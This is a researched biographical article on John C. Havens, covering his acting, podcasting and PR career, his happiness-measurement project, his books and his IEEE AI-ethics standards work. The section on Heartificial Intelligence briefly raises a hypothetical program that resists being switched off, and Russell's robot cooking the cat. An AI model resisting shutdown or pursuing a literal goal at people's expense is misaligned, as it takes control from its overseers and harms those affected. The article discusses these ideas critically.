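# John C. Havens: from actor and journalist to AI ethics at IEEE

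## Who is John C. Havens, and what did he do before he turned to AI?

John C. Havens is an American writer and former actor who works on ethics and sustainability at IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In 2016 he became executive director of its programme on the ethics of artificial intelligence. His staff profile, the IEEE Standards Association's *John C. Havens*, now lists him as Director of Emerging Technologies and Strategic Development, and Global Director of Planet Positive 2030, IEEE's sustainability programme. He was still leading that programme at the end of 2025, according to the notice for IEEE's online town hall *SusTech Talk December 2025* (2025), which lists him as the programme's Global Lead and Maike Luiken as its chair.

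IEEE is a worldwide professional association of engineers. Havens works for the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of IEEE that develops and publishes technical standards. A standard is a document on how something is to be built, tested or managed, and the members of a working group settle its text by consensus. The most familiar IEEE example is 802.11, the family of Wi-Fi standards that lets a laptop from one maker connect to a router from another.

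Havens came to AI in middle age, after working in acting, media and public relations. He graduated from Messiah, a Christian college in Pennsylvania, in 1991, and acted in New York for about fifteen years. By the end of 2006 he was writing about podcasting for the website About.com. In 2008 he was a vice president at BlogTalkRadio, an internet radio company, and published his first book. He then took a senior job at the public relations firm Porter Novelli. In March 2013 he launched the H(app)athon Project, a nonprofit that aimed to measure happiness using smartphones, and a year later he published *Hacking H(app)iness*. He also wrote for Mashable and The Guardian. His book on AI, *Heartificial Intelligence*, came out in 2016, the year he took the IEEE post.

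### Acting in New York

Havens's author notes emphasize his first career, acting. According to Porchlight Books' *About John Havens*, he spent more than fifteen years as a professional actor in New York, "appearing in principal roles on Broadway, on television, and in film." The databases show him in small roles, though a reader outside the theatre would probably take "principal" to mean leading.

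Playbill's *John C. Havens (Performer)* lists one Broadway production, *Steel Pier*, a musical by John Kander and Fred Ebb, the songwriters of *Cabaret* and *Chicago*. It opened on 24 April 1997 and closed after 76 performances. The story is about a dance marathon. Havens played a contestant in the original cast, and Playbill credits him as both Luke Adams and "Couple #32".

The German database entry *John C. Havens* lists him in three television episodes of *Law & Order* between 1995 and 2005, as Dr. Jon Lehmann, and in one episode each of *Law & Order: Special Victims Unit*, *Hope & Faith* and *Spin City*, in which he played a waiter. AllMovie's *John C. Havens* lists ten films from 1998 to 2008. He played Steve in *The Last Days of Disco* and a museum technician in the 1999 remake of *The Thomas Crown Affair*. He also played two doormen, a policeman, a fight commentator and a character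 credited as "Client Rep #1".

"Principal" is a contract term, though, and it covers much more than leads. In the clauses that Law Insider's *Principal Actor* collects from agreements with Actors' Equity, the American stage union, a principal is any actor on an Equity contract who is not hired for chorus work. The *Young Performers Handbook* (2022) from SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, instead separates principal performers from background actors, or extras. The usual test is whether the performer speaks, and one line can be enough, according to CMSLA's *SAG-AFTRA Compliance*, a guide for advertisers, though the union's contract for commercials can count silent performers as principals too. The phrase in Havens's notes is therefore very likely true of his screen work. It may also be true of *Steel Pier*, where he had a named part, but a cast list does not show each actor's contract, and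 "roles on Broadway" is generous for a single show.

### Podcasting, a first book and public relations

Havens moved out of acting through podcasting. He was the first podcasting "guide" at About.com, then a large reference site with a named guide in charge of each subject, according to his guest biography on Podchaser, a podcast directory. An organiser of a Toronto podcasting event also gave him that title in a blog post, *What's a Podcamp & Do I Need a Tent?* (11 December 2006), so his own notes are not the only source for the date. The Motivational Speakers Agency, which books his talks, credits him with more than 200 articles and 50 podcasts for the site. He was also lead organiser of PodCamp NYC, a social media "unconference" that, by the Podchaser biography's count, drew 850 participants in one year. He then became vice president of business development at BlogTalkRadio.

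He wrote *Tactical Transparency* with Shel Holtz, a communications consultant, while he was in that job. The two recorded their fifty or so interviews on BlogTalkRadio, where anybody could listen to them in full. The book was published in November 2008, though catalogues disagree about the year. Holtz (2008), in *The first copy of Tactical Transparency*, gave the official release date as 8 November, and the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page, *Tactical Transparency* (2008), lists 25 November. Libraries enter the book as Holtz and Havens (2009), *Tactical Transparency*, because the publisher, Jossey-Bass, printed a 2009 copyright date.

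The book is for company leaders and assumes that they can no longer choose to stay closed, because customers and employees discuss a firm online whether or not it takes part. Holtz and Havens call this "forced transparency". In response, "tactical" transparency has leaders deliberately choose what to open up and which tools to use. According to getAbstract's *Summary of Tactical Transparency*, Holtz and Havens advise executives to speak openly, above all in a crisis, share their strategy with investors, explain how their decisions turned out, and train employees to represent the company in public. They also advise keeping trade secrets and employees' private details confidential, and warn against publishing too much data online.

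Some of the advice is concrete. Clear Thinking's *Tactical Transparency* (2009), a review by a blogger who knew both men, quotes a passage proposing that a project leader replace the usual memo with a blog that includes setbacks and requests for help as well as milestones. Several chapters end with a list of next steps, and one gives a plan for changing a whole organisation. getAbstract recommended the book but worried that its authors were "overly enthusiastic about their topic". Reviewers later made the same complaint about Havens's second book.

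Porter Novelli then hired him as executive vice president for social media. His clients there included Gillette, HP and Merck, according to the Porchlight note. His biographies don't mention how the job ended. Adweek's *Former Porter Novelli Exec Joins Yoxi* reported that the firm had cut him and other executives in summer layoffs. It also reported that he had then consulted for Yoxi, a media organisation for social entrepreneurs, before joining it as head of strategy and engagement.

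### The H(app)athon Project

Messiah University's alumni profile of Havens, *Hacking H(app)iness*, traces his next venture to the period when he was leaving public relations and grieving for his father. He asked himself, "What is the measure of my life?"

He looked for the answer in positive psychology. Jill Belli, a scholar at the City University of New York, calls this field "the science of human flourishing" in *Unhappy?*, her paper on happiness apps. Flourishing is a judgement about how a life is going over time, based on whether it has purpose and whether the person acts on what he or she cares about. It differs from mood, which is how somebody feels at a given moment. Someone can be cheerful all week while neglecting the family that matters most to them. Havens made the same distinction in Sustainable Brands, writing that people should use technology to raise "their long-term wellbeing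 versus just their mood." Belli regards positive psychology as essentially utopian because its practitioners find the present unsatisfactory and set out to make something better, a description that fits Havens's plans fairly well.

The H(app)athon Project began on 20 March 2013, the first United Nations International Day of Happiness, with workshops planned in nine places from London to Bhutan. Participants played a game to rescue a fictional country named Eudaimonia, after Aristotle's word for flourishing. *Claim Your Value Discover Your MeDP Versus the GDP*, the project's launch announcement, describes the plan. Volunteers would answer questions on their phones for two weeks or longer. From that summer, the phones would also supply data such as location, biometric readings, social media activity and the sound of the user's voice. A machine learning program would use the answers and data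 to identify what correlated with each person's wellbeing and produce a score, the Personal Happiness Indicator or "MeDP" (a pun on GDP, gross domestic product). Most surveys instead infer an individual's wellbeing from questions written for a population. The project would then match each user with a way to help other people, on the theory that helping would make the user happier too.

Havens gathered about forty committee members for this, according to the launch announcement, including people from Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the United Nations Development Programme and the University of Pennsylvania's World Well-Being Project. Mary Czerwinski, the Microsoft researcher on the list, told Rob Knies in *H(app)athon Project* that she hoped for worldwide data on emotional health that would let leaders compare nations. Some governments were already collecting wellbeing indicators of this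 kind, and Havens carried the idea into his later work.

The project planned its real test in Somerville, Massachusetts, which had surveyed residents about their happiness since 2011. In June 2013 the H(app)athon Project (2013) announced a partnership with the city, which it described as the first time any government had used sensor-based happiness measurement to inform policy. Havens told Boston magazine, in *Somerville Will Measure Residents’ Happiness With a Mobile App*, that the app would combine people's answers with "passive data" such as location. If a person's happiness scores dropped whenever their phone was at the office, he explained, that part of their life needed attention. City Hall staff would try the app first. The whole city was to have it by autumn, according to the City of Somerville's *Somerville Partners with Tech Group to Boost Happiness with Mobile App*.

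Daniel Hadley, who ran Somerville's statistics office, told Rebecca Tuhus-Dubrow of the magazine Next City that the collaboration "kind of fizzled" because smartphone data would be unrepresentative and would probably leave out the elderly. The city had already had this problem with a paper survey. In 2011 it mailed a questionnaire to all of its roughly 27,000 households, and only 22 percent replied, presumably those with the time and the inclination. In 2013 it chose about 400 residents at random and sent them repeat mailings and a two-dollar bill. Only 194 completed the survey, but they were 48 percent of those asked, so the results probably gave a truer picture of the city. An app would have repeated the first survey's problem, because only smartphone owners who chose to install it would have taken part. When the city announced the partnership, Hadley had argued that smartphone use was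 rising fast across income, age and ethnic groups, but by the following year he evidently thought it had not risen enough.

In March 2014, the H(app)athon Project (2014) released something more modest, a values survey on its website. Users first ranked what mattered to them, then answered two short questionnaires a day for two weeks. The program compared their answers with their rankings, gave each user a score and suggested a local organisation to volunteer for. Margaret Kern, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the study, and the project was testing the survey in Reading, Pennsylvania, alongside workshops for residents and city officials. The announcement cites research showing that people are happier when they are altruistic and live by their values. It reports no results from the project's own users, so it was still unknown whether the matching made anyone happier.

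The sensor app was due on 20 March 2014. That spring, a reviewer for the website Rewire Me tried to download it and wrote in his article, *Hacking H(app)iness*, that it was "not quite ready". He expected it by the end of the year. No evidence of a release or an announced closure has turned up since. The project seems to have lapsed, and Havens's current IEEE profile doesn't mention it.

### *Hacking H(app)iness* and the privacy objection

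In the book that came out with the survey, Havens argues that companies already collect a detailed record of what people do and earn money from it, while those people get "a few coupons or rewards points", as Kirkus Reviews paraphrases him in its review of *Hacking Happiness*. He wants individuals to own that record so they can learn which habits and activities do them good, and share or sell the data on their own terms. Drawing on the finding from positive psychology that altruism raises happiness, he expects people who track themselves honestly to end up doing more for others. He hopes measures of happiness will eventually replace GDP as the gauge of a country's wealth.

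The obvious objection is privacy, since a phone that logs its owner's movements, pulse and tone of voice creates a record that advertisers, employers and governments would like to have. Havens replied that the data exist anyway, and that the harm comes from other people controlling them. To give people that control, the H(app)athon Project was working with John Clippinger of the MIT Media Lab to pilot Open Mustard Seed, a framework in which each person keeps their data in a private, secure store.

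Kirkus called the assumption that people could profit from their data, let alone control it, "a rose-colored view". On its page for *Hacking H(app)iness*, the publisher, Penguin Random House, quotes only the first half of that sentence, which praises the book for opening an important conversation.

Havens's own scenarios raise a further difficulty with data ownership. In one, which Sustainable Brands' *Can Taking Control of Our Personal Data Change the World?* retells, a nightclub bouncer scans the faces of people in the queue to see what each has done for others, and turns away anyone without the right credentials. Everyone in the queue may own their data and have the right to withhold it, but anyone who does so stays outside. That right is of little use when exercising it means being shut out of a nightclub or, more seriously, a job. Havens looked forward to a world in which people's deeds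 are visible and their reputations rest on them, which is hard to reconcile with his promise of control.

The Rewire Me reviewer admitted that much of the book irritated him. He said he would rather see people put their devices down and listen to one another, and to "the still small voice" that no sensor could pick up. Havens replied in the comments on 15 April 2014. He thanked the reviewer, said he especially loved that line, and added that he found such listening "more and more challenging to do", particularly where technology was concerned.

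## What did he argue about AI as a journalist and in Heartificial Intelligence?

Havens traces his work on AI ethics to interviews he did as a reporter for Mashable, a news site about technology and culture. He asked people what the code of ethics for AI was, and they referred him to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov, a science fiction writer, invented the laws for a 1942 short story. Under them, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey any order that causes no such harm, and may protect itself only if doing so breaks neither of the first two laws. Many of Asimov's plots depend on the laws failing, so they were a poor guide for companies with real products.

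In a 2018 interview, Havens said this work began "about eight years ago", or roughly 2010. The earliest sign of his writing on AI found so far is in Synthetic Daisies' *Fear and Loathing in Robotistan* (2013), a blog post of 20 August that discusses a "recent" Mashable op-ed by him. His Goodreads biography, which seems to date from about 2016, mentions three years of work on technology and wellbeing, which also suggests a start around 2013. He may well have been asking questions before he published anything, but the evidence fits 2013 better than 2010.

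### Two articles for Mashable

According to Synthetic Daisies, Havens gave two reasons to fear AI in the 2013 op-ed: it tends to get things wrong, and people tend to trust it too much. The blogger attributed most "robo-angst" to fear of the unknown. But both of Havens's concerns could arise without a robot uprising, for example if a satnav directed a lorry down a footpath and the driver followed it.

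That op-ed may be the article that grew into his book. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Havens (2016) recalls writing about AI for Mashable "a few years back" because he wanted something between complete acceptance and complete rejection of the technology. The research depressed him. He found a field growing quickly without industry-wide safety standards, whose developers kept saying they needed to understand the ethical issues while building systems they might not be able to control.

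Two years after the op-ed, Havens (2015) argued for standards in another Mashable article, *The importance of human innovation in A.I. ethics*, dated 3 October. He wrote that without standards based on values, the biases of AI's manufacturers would become everybody's code of ethics. He didn't think the manufacturers should carry that burden alone, and he asked readers to stop "vilifying the AI community" and work with it to define a good life alongside these machines.

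His example was Lucid, an AI company in Austin, Texas, that had just set up an Ethics Advisory Panel led by Kay Firth-Butterfield. The panel worked separately from the analytics business, and someone from Firth-Butterfield's office sat on every core product team. Havens contrasted this with Google, which had said it was creating a similar board when it bought the AI firm DeepMind in January 2014 but had shown the public nothing since. The comparison is a little generous to Lucid, because Havens relied on the company's founder and Firth-Butterfield. Neither of them names a product that the panel changed or stopped in the long extract that survives on The Living Library, a site about innovation in governance.

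### From delegation to values

The first half of *Heartificial Intelligence*, published on 2 February 2016, describes where Havens thinks AI is taking people, and the second proposes remedies. He worries mostly about people delegating personal choices to algorithms. He accepts that his children may never learn to use a paper map, but he is uncomfortable that they might be unable to find a partner without an algorithm. He argues that people who hand over such choices lose the habit of looking inward, and asks how machines will know what we value "if we don't know ourselves". He told The Huffington Post that people had "a five- maybe 10-year window" to state their values before algorithms and the organisations tracking them decided on their behalf, but he didn't say how anyone could tell when that window had closed.

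He also makes an economic argument, continuing from *Hacking H(app)iness*. Governments judge progress by GDP and companies judge it by profit, and machines need neither insurance nor breaks. In his view, a company that cares only about growth has therefore already invited automation, even if its managers never discuss it. The same focus on profit shapes advertising. Companies track people to sell them things, so their algorithms profile them as shoppers and miss the rest of the person.

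Havens makes the ethical argument in the ninth chapter, "Mandating Morals". Technology and Society, an IEEE magazine, reprinted pages 157 to 168. He starts from the premise that people must identify their values before they can program them into machines. He had planned to write an "Artificial Intelligence Ethics Manifesto" for the chapter but gave up because he decided that no list of ten rules would be enough.

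He explains why using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948 after almost two years of drafting. A programmer who tried to apply its articles to AI would get stuck almost immediately, even though they look like good candidates for AI values. They state, for example, that everyone has the right to life, liberty and security of person, and that nobody may be subjected to torture or degrading treatment. "Liberty" might mean that a program is free to modify itself outside existing law, or nearly the opposite, that its human operators are free to control it. Havens also wonders what would be "degrading" for a machine, and suggests pornography or insider trading.

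He then takes up a remark by Hernán Santa Cruz, the Chilean delegate who helped to draft the Declaration, that the supreme value of the human person comes from "the fact of existing". Havens observes that if existing were enough for a machine too, Google's self-driving cars would already deserve rights. This is an odd turn, because whether machines have rights is a separate question from which values they should follow, and he needed to answer only the second. Santa Cruz's phrase about the right "to fully develop one's personality" is more useful to him, because he fears that pervasive algorithms will stop people from doing so.

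Havens still ends by calling for a new Universal Declaration, written for life with autonomous machines. It would have the same vagueness he has just complained about. It could still be useful, because states also agreed on general principles in the original declaration and wrote treaties with more exact obligations later. A declaration on AI could begin the same way, but it would not solve the programmer's problem.

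### Why ethics has to come first

Havens gives two arguments for building ethics into a system from the start of design. The more dramatic one comes from James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* is about the dangers of superhuman AI. Barrat distinguishes "designed" systems, in which people write all the code and can check it, from "evolved" ones such as neural networks, whose workings emerge from a process that nobody directs line by line. In what he calls the "inscrutability paradox", the makers of evolved systems may intend them to be friendly but cannot inspect their workings to see whether they are.

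Havens concludes that it may become impossible to switch off a program that has a directive to stay on, and that ethical standards are useless unless they are built in at the earliest stage. The first conclusion doesn't follow just from a machine being hard to understand. An engineer can switch off a machine she doesn't understand unless it also has a reason to prevent her and some means of doing it. The second conflicts with Barrat's own distinction, because nobody can write a value into a neural network as a line of code and then check that it is there. Building in ethics early would have to mean choosing the training data and deciding what the training rewards, and the result would still need testing.

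Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab with a background in law and social robotics, gave Havens a more ordinary argument, and it holds up better. She told him that robot builders' simple early design decisions set standards that are very hard to change later. When she raised privacy or security with them, they often replied, "Oh. I should have thought about that." She blamed universities, where engineers build first and leave social scientists to work out the regulation. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, told Havens that most researchers regard people who write about ethics as "either being obvious or pompous".

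Facebook had just supplied an example in December 2014, when its Year in Review feature set users' most popular pictures in a holiday frame with dancing cartoon figures. The web designer Eric Meyer opened Facebook and found in the frame a picture of his daughter, who had died six months earlier. The program was not especially intelligent or hard to understand, but apparently nobody designing it had considered that a much-liked photograph might be a painful one. A designer who had could have asked users before showing them anything.

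### The robot at the lift and the cat in the oven

Havens looked at several other places the values could come from if a list won't do. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who spoke at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin in January 2015, proposed asking ethicists to judge particular cases in which people are likely to use autonomous systems, then building principles from the judgments they agree on. The Andersons expected this to work because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other.

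AJung Moon, then a doctoral student in human-robot interaction at the University of British Columbia, asked the public instead. Her Open Roboethics Initiative let visitors to its website suggest and vote on ethical questions. For one experiment, Moon's group filmed a delivery robot meeting different people while waiting for a lift in a busy building. Participants in an online discussion said what they thought the robot should do, and the group treated their answers as data about acceptable behaviour that engineers could program into a robot. When a person in a wheelchair is waiting too, the robot offers to take the next lift.

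Most people would probably do the same. Havens asks whether the person in the wheelchair might find it condescending, and what the robot should do in a country that treats women as second-class citizens. His questions expose a weakness in polling. A vote shows what most voters find acceptable, so a robot that follows it will act on any prejudice most of them share. Havens wonders whether manufacturers might supply a "human base level" of ethics for each culture to adapt, but he doesn't say who would set the level or how far a culture could depart from it.

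Russell's approach, inverse reinforcement learning, learns from people's behaviour without asking them anything. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the program tries different actions until it finds the ones that score highest. In the inverse method, the program watches what people do and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would score at least as well as the alternatives. It can then use that function to guide its own actions.

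Russell explained to Havens why this might help. Suppose somebody tells a robot to cook dinner no matter what, and the fridge is empty, so the robot puts the cat in the oven. "That's cooking dinner," Russell said, "what's wrong with that?" The owner never mentioned the cat because people giving instructions leave out the goals that everyone takes for granted. A robot that had watched the household for a month would have seen the family buy cat food, pay the vet and order pizza when the cupboards were bare. A reward function that fits this behavior would value the cat's life far more than a home-cooked meal.

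Havens thought this offered "a solid methodology" for ethical standards, though he described it rather loosely as observing how machines respond to people. It also undermines his premise, because nobody in that household had to identify "not eating the cat" as a value before the robot could learn it. Havens partly conceded the point in his introduction, where he wrote that many AI methods work by observing how people behave and so are "already codifying our values", often without asking.

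The method has a serious gap, however, which his own exercises for readers help to show. He describes someone who ranks family at 10 out of 10 and discovers, after three weeks of keeping score, that he spends no time with them. A machine that had only watched this man would infer that he prefers the office. Perhaps he does, but he may also be afraid of losing his job, or have drifted into a habit he regrets, and the record of his movements looks the same in each case. Even without these complications, many different reward functions can account for the same behaviour. One that scores every outcome at zero fits any behaviour, since no action then does better than any other. The program needs further assumptions about how people choose, or it needs to ask them.

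Machines can pick up values that nobody has listed, but without some statement from the people concerned, they may pick up the wrong ones. That is a good reason to want people to state their values, though it differs from the one Havens gave. He comes closer to it when he jokes that machines will otherwise take their ethics from YouTube or *The Real Housewives of New Jersey*.

Developers now do write values down. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and explains why. It generally favours good judgement over fixed rules. Havens was right that ten rules would be too few, but he had also warned in Mashable about manufacturers writing the values themselves, as Anthropic has done.

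### Scenes and exercises

Each chapter opens with a piece of fiction, usually with Havens in it. In the first, set in 2021, a doctor tells him that his nine-year-old daughter needs a chip in her brain to control young-onset Parkinson's disease. He asks whether somebody could hack it and how she will explain it to airport security. The doctor replies that the chip will always be with her, but "unless you do this procedure, she won't be." By 2028 she is sixteen, and a polite, good-looking robot named Rob has come to take her out. Havens is one of the few writers still in work, and has kept his job by calling himself a "human journalist". In another chapter, his grown-up son sends an android copy of himself to visit in his place.

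Havens imagined the brain chip to deal with his own anxiety. He realised that he would accept a technology he feared if it kept his daughter alive, and he wanted readers to go through something similar. He used a similar scenario two years later in *While We Remain*, an essay for the Wilson Quarterly in which a voice reads his brain waves and refuses him coffee until he has taken his antidepressants (Havens, 2018).

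In the main exercise, Values by Design, readers score twelve values, such as family and health, from 1 to 10 by how much each matters to them. Then, every evening for three weeks, they score how well they lived up to each one. The exercise closely resembles the H(app)athon Project's 2014 survey but lasts a week longer. Another exercise covers gratitude, altruism and purpose, which Havens expects people to need more once machines have taken their jobs.

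He hoped that machines could eventually use the scores too. A self-driving car, for instance, might take into account that its owner's faith would lead her to give up her life to spare a stranger's. But the same setting would also let an owner choose to hit the stranger, who has no say in either case. Nor could a car work out when to swerve from a 10 for family and an 8 for health. Havens admits that Values by Design won't save the world and fairly presents it as one way for a person to keep track of their values.

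### Reviews

Kirkus Reviews (2015), which had found Havens's previous book too optimistic about personal data, called *Heartificial Intelligence* "an astute philosophical meditation" and its self-help exercises "ingenious". The publisher's page quotes Jacqueline Cutler of NJ.com, who thought Havens "a smart, agile writer" who was good at distilling complex topics, and ZDNet's reviewer, who liked the way he pushes readers to find their own answers. It also carries endorsements from Barrat and from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whom Havens interviewed for the book. Both men's ideas appear in the book, so their praise is less independent. Omohundro also gave Havens one of his better closing lines by answering "What is human happiness?" when asked which question he wished people would ask him.

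The most detailed criticism came from Sara Watson, a technology critic whose work Havens cites. In her Goodreads review of 9 February 2016, she disclosed that the two had talked about their shared interests and that he had sent her a copy. She agreed with him that intelligent systems need ethical oversight and that the debate had become too polarised. But she thought he had mixed up AI, robots, automation and targeted advertising so much that readers could not tell which of them to worry about. The introduction supports her criticism, because Havens explains there that AI is "artificial" because advertisers see people only as buyers, which plays on the word instead of defining the term.

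Watson also objected to the scenes, in which a father frets over technology that affects his daughter's body and her boyfriend. She pointed out that Havens admits he doesn't know how coding values would work in practice. His closest attempt at an answer is a fictional company, Moralign, that manages values centrally and applies them to everyone's devices. This centralized approach fits poorly with a book about people working out their own values.

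Other readers on Goodreads were divided, with 85 ratings averaging about 3.5 out of 5. Several praised the scenes for making the ethical questions vivid, while others thought them too long or too numerous. In a comment there two days before publication, Havens called the fiction a risk, since he normally wrote non-fiction, and said he had felt that reporting alone could not convey how complicated the subject was. He added that he wasn't objective, having written the book, but was "really proud of it."

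## How did a writer come to run IEEE's AI ethics programme, and what did he do there?

As a reporter, Havens had been asking what the code of ethics for AI was. By his account, he took an idea for answering that question to Konstantinos Karachalios, then managing director of the IEEE Standards Association, who was already working on related questions. Karachalios had trained in nuclear reactor safety and worked on public policy at the European Patent Office. He gave his own reasons in Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, warning that building first and thinking about the harm later "may take humanity to places where nobody wants to go".

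In his IEEE SA slides, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Adam Newman dates the first informal work to late 2015 and the public launch to April 2016. The informal work had already begun when the book *Heartificial Intelligence* came out between those dates. In its launch release, IEEE quoted Karachalios and did not mention Havens. It invited anyone working on the ethics of autonomous systems to join the new Global Initiative, whose committees would suggest standards and wording for codes of conduct.

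Havens organised the work as executive director, and volunteers wrote the text in committees. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at the Sorbonne, chaired the Initiative, as the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Now Available! Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition!* notes. Havens was still executive director in December 2021, according to IDSC's *Guest Speaker John C. Havens* (2021), a notice for a talk at the University of Miami.

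One of those volunteers, the robotics professor Alan Winfield, described the first year in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). He co-chaired the committee on general principles, which worked mostly by phone to "a very demanding timetable", and he met many of his colleagues for the first time in The Hague at the end of August. He thought they would not have published anything by December without Havens's "extraordinary energy and enthusiasm". Winfield credits Havens with getting the document finished rather than with writing it. He was celebrating a shared success and had reason to be generous, but he had seen the work firsthand.

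### Three versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*

That document was the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, released for public comment on 13 December 2016. More than a hundred people had worked on it in eight committees, which together listed over eighty issues in their fields and suggested what to do about them. Some issues were about engineers' training and work, such as degree courses without ethics and staff with no power to raise concerns. The committee on weapons wanted meaningful human control over them, with audit trails to show who was responsible. The committee on personal data asked whether everyone might have an "algorithmic guardian" to look after their information.

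Some of this sounds like Havens. The summary invokes *eudaimonia*, as the H(app)athon game had, and proposes wellbeing as "our metric for progress in the algorithmic age". But while Havens's book had called for a new Universal Declaration, the committee on embedding values thought that the values to build into a machine are mostly specific to a community and a task. Designers should therefore first find out the norms of the people affected, then implement them, then check the result. IEEE published the draft as collective work, so no passage can be attributed to him with confidence.

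The public sent in more than 200 pages of comments. Havens has said that over half of the responses called the draft Western. IEEE had promised to publish the comments, so his figure should be checkable. In response, the Initiative added a chapter on classical ethics that went beyond European philosophy to include Buddhist, Shinto and Ubuntu traditions (Ubuntu is a southern African ethic that defines people through their relations with others). It also recruited members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. By the second draft, in December 2017, IEEE counted more than 250 contributors and 120 issues, and the document had grown from eight sections to thirteen.

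That draft drew another 300 pages of comments. The first edition followed in 2019, though sources disagree about the date. CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose staff had contributed, reported on 25 March in *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019) that IEEE had launched it "today". Horizon's *IEEE Working Group P7003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias* (2019) had given the same date in advance. But the IEEE Standards Association's slides, *IEEE Initiatives in Autonomous & Intelligent Systems* (2019), dated 26 March, list the launch as still to come on 10 April, and NSPE's *IEEE Releases Ethics Guide in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Design* (2019) also puts it in April. The March date is better supported, because CSER reported the launch after it had happened. The April date may refer to a launch event, or the slides may have been out of date.

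The number of authors is even less certain. Horizon reported that more than 850 professionals were involved in the Initiative. IEEE's website claimed that over a thousand people "helped write, edit, and review" the edition, according to text that Alberto Cammozzo (2019) copied to a mailing list in *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition (EAD1e)*. CSER refers to "thousands of experts" over the three years. These counts probably include people who only sent in comments, so none of them is a good measure of how many people wrote the book.

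### Who used it?

According to Havens's official biographies, the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy) and IBM have used the report. The IEEE Standards Association was a little more careful in its 2019 slides, writing that the drafts "informed collaborations" with the UN and the OECD and "influenced" IBM's guide for its designers, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. CSER made a similar claim about the UN and the OECD, but its wording is close to IEEE's own, so it adds little evidence.

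The OECD is the easiest of the three to confirm. Its book *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) describes the Global Initiative and includes the second draft in a long list of guidelines from companies, researchers and public bodies. Karachalios had also made a submission to an OECD conference on AI in Paris in October 2017. OECD staff clearly knew the report, but it is unclear whether it influenced the AI principles that OECD members adopted in 2019, since they had many similar lists to draw on.

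There is more evidence that the UN and IBM had contact with IEEE's programme than that they used its work. Amandeep Gill, who ran the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, joined a council that Havens directed. Havens (2022) says in *The Role of Ethically Aligned Design for Business* that IBM employees sat on the committee that worked on a later business edition. Ideas could easily have passed between IEEE and IBM in either direction through that committee.

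Academic critics complained, more basically, that nothing happens to a company that ignores guidelines of this kind. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford ethicist, argued in 2019 that AI developers lack the professional and legal accountability that gives medical ethics its force. He wrote that the hard part, turning values into good practice, is "kicked down the road like the proverbial can," a line that Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) quote with approval in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*. Other critics add that guidelines cover how engineers build a product but not the business model that determines what they build. For example, a team can make an advertising system fairer and more transparent without anyone asking whether the company should be tracking people.

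Unlike most groups that wrote guidelines, IEEE could answer the first complaint, because it also makes standards. An auditor can check a company's work against a standard, a customer can require the standard in a contract, and a legislature can write it into law.

### From a report to a standard

The Initiative could not issue standards itself. As Havens explained in Standards University's *Ethically Aligned Standards* (2017), it recommended projects to IEEE SA, which set up a working group for each one it approved. The working group writes a draft, a larger group votes and comments on it, and the IEEE SA Standards Board gives final approval. Until then, the standard's number begins with P, for "project".

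By 2019 there were fourteen projects, P7000 to P7013. Their subjects included the transparency of autonomous systems, data privacy, algorithmic bias, children's and employees' data, machines that nudge people, safe failure, wellbeing, the trustworthiness of news sites, and facial analysis. Progress was slow. Horizon, whose researchers helped run the group on bias, hoped for a ballot by the end of 2019, but IEEE didn't publish the standard, IEEE 7003-2024, until January 2025.

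P7000 was the first and most ambitious. It was meant to give engineers a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. Havens was the working group's first chair. The method came largely from his vice chair, Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who had published a textbook on the subject. She recalls in Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022) that she wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. The group then answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. In the last ballot, 77 people voted and 93 percent approved. The Standards Board passed IEEE 7000 on 16 June 2021, and IEEE (2021) announced it that September.

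Ali Hessami was chair by then. The front matter, reprinted in ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), does not include Havens among the 43 working group members, but acknowledges his "contributions" in a separate line. He was also in the pool of voters. He therefore helped to start the standard and presumably continued to bring it people and publicity, but Spiekermann, Hessami and their colleagues developed it.

### One value in one product

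The standard gives companies no list of values to adopt. Havens had reached a similar view when he gave up on his ten-rule manifesto, and Spiekermann and Winkler offer a small example of what can go wrong with lists. Students in Vienna studied a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical problem. Another group visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location to get it.

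*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) illustrates the process with a start-up used as a test while the standard was still in draft. Patients would talk by video to a general practitioner, who would give a first diagnosis and refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly. This example follows one value, privacy, through the process.

The team first describes the service, including where the data goes. In this case, one outside company would carry the video calls and another would store the health records, so a leak at either would harm patients whatever the start-up did. The team then works out who is affected. Here it named twenty groups, including students wanting a sick note on exam day, elderly people without internet access, and young doctors with too little reputation to earn a good rating.

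Representatives of these groups then answer three questions, each from a tradition in moral philosophy. What good and bad consequences could the system have? What would it do to people's character if everyone used it? Which of the values at stake matter so much that protecting them should be a universal law? The standard encourages a fourth question from a tradition of the culture where the system will be used, which partly addresses the complaint about Western bias. The start-up's business plan had mentioned twelve values. The exercise produced 467 possible effects, 214 of them negative.

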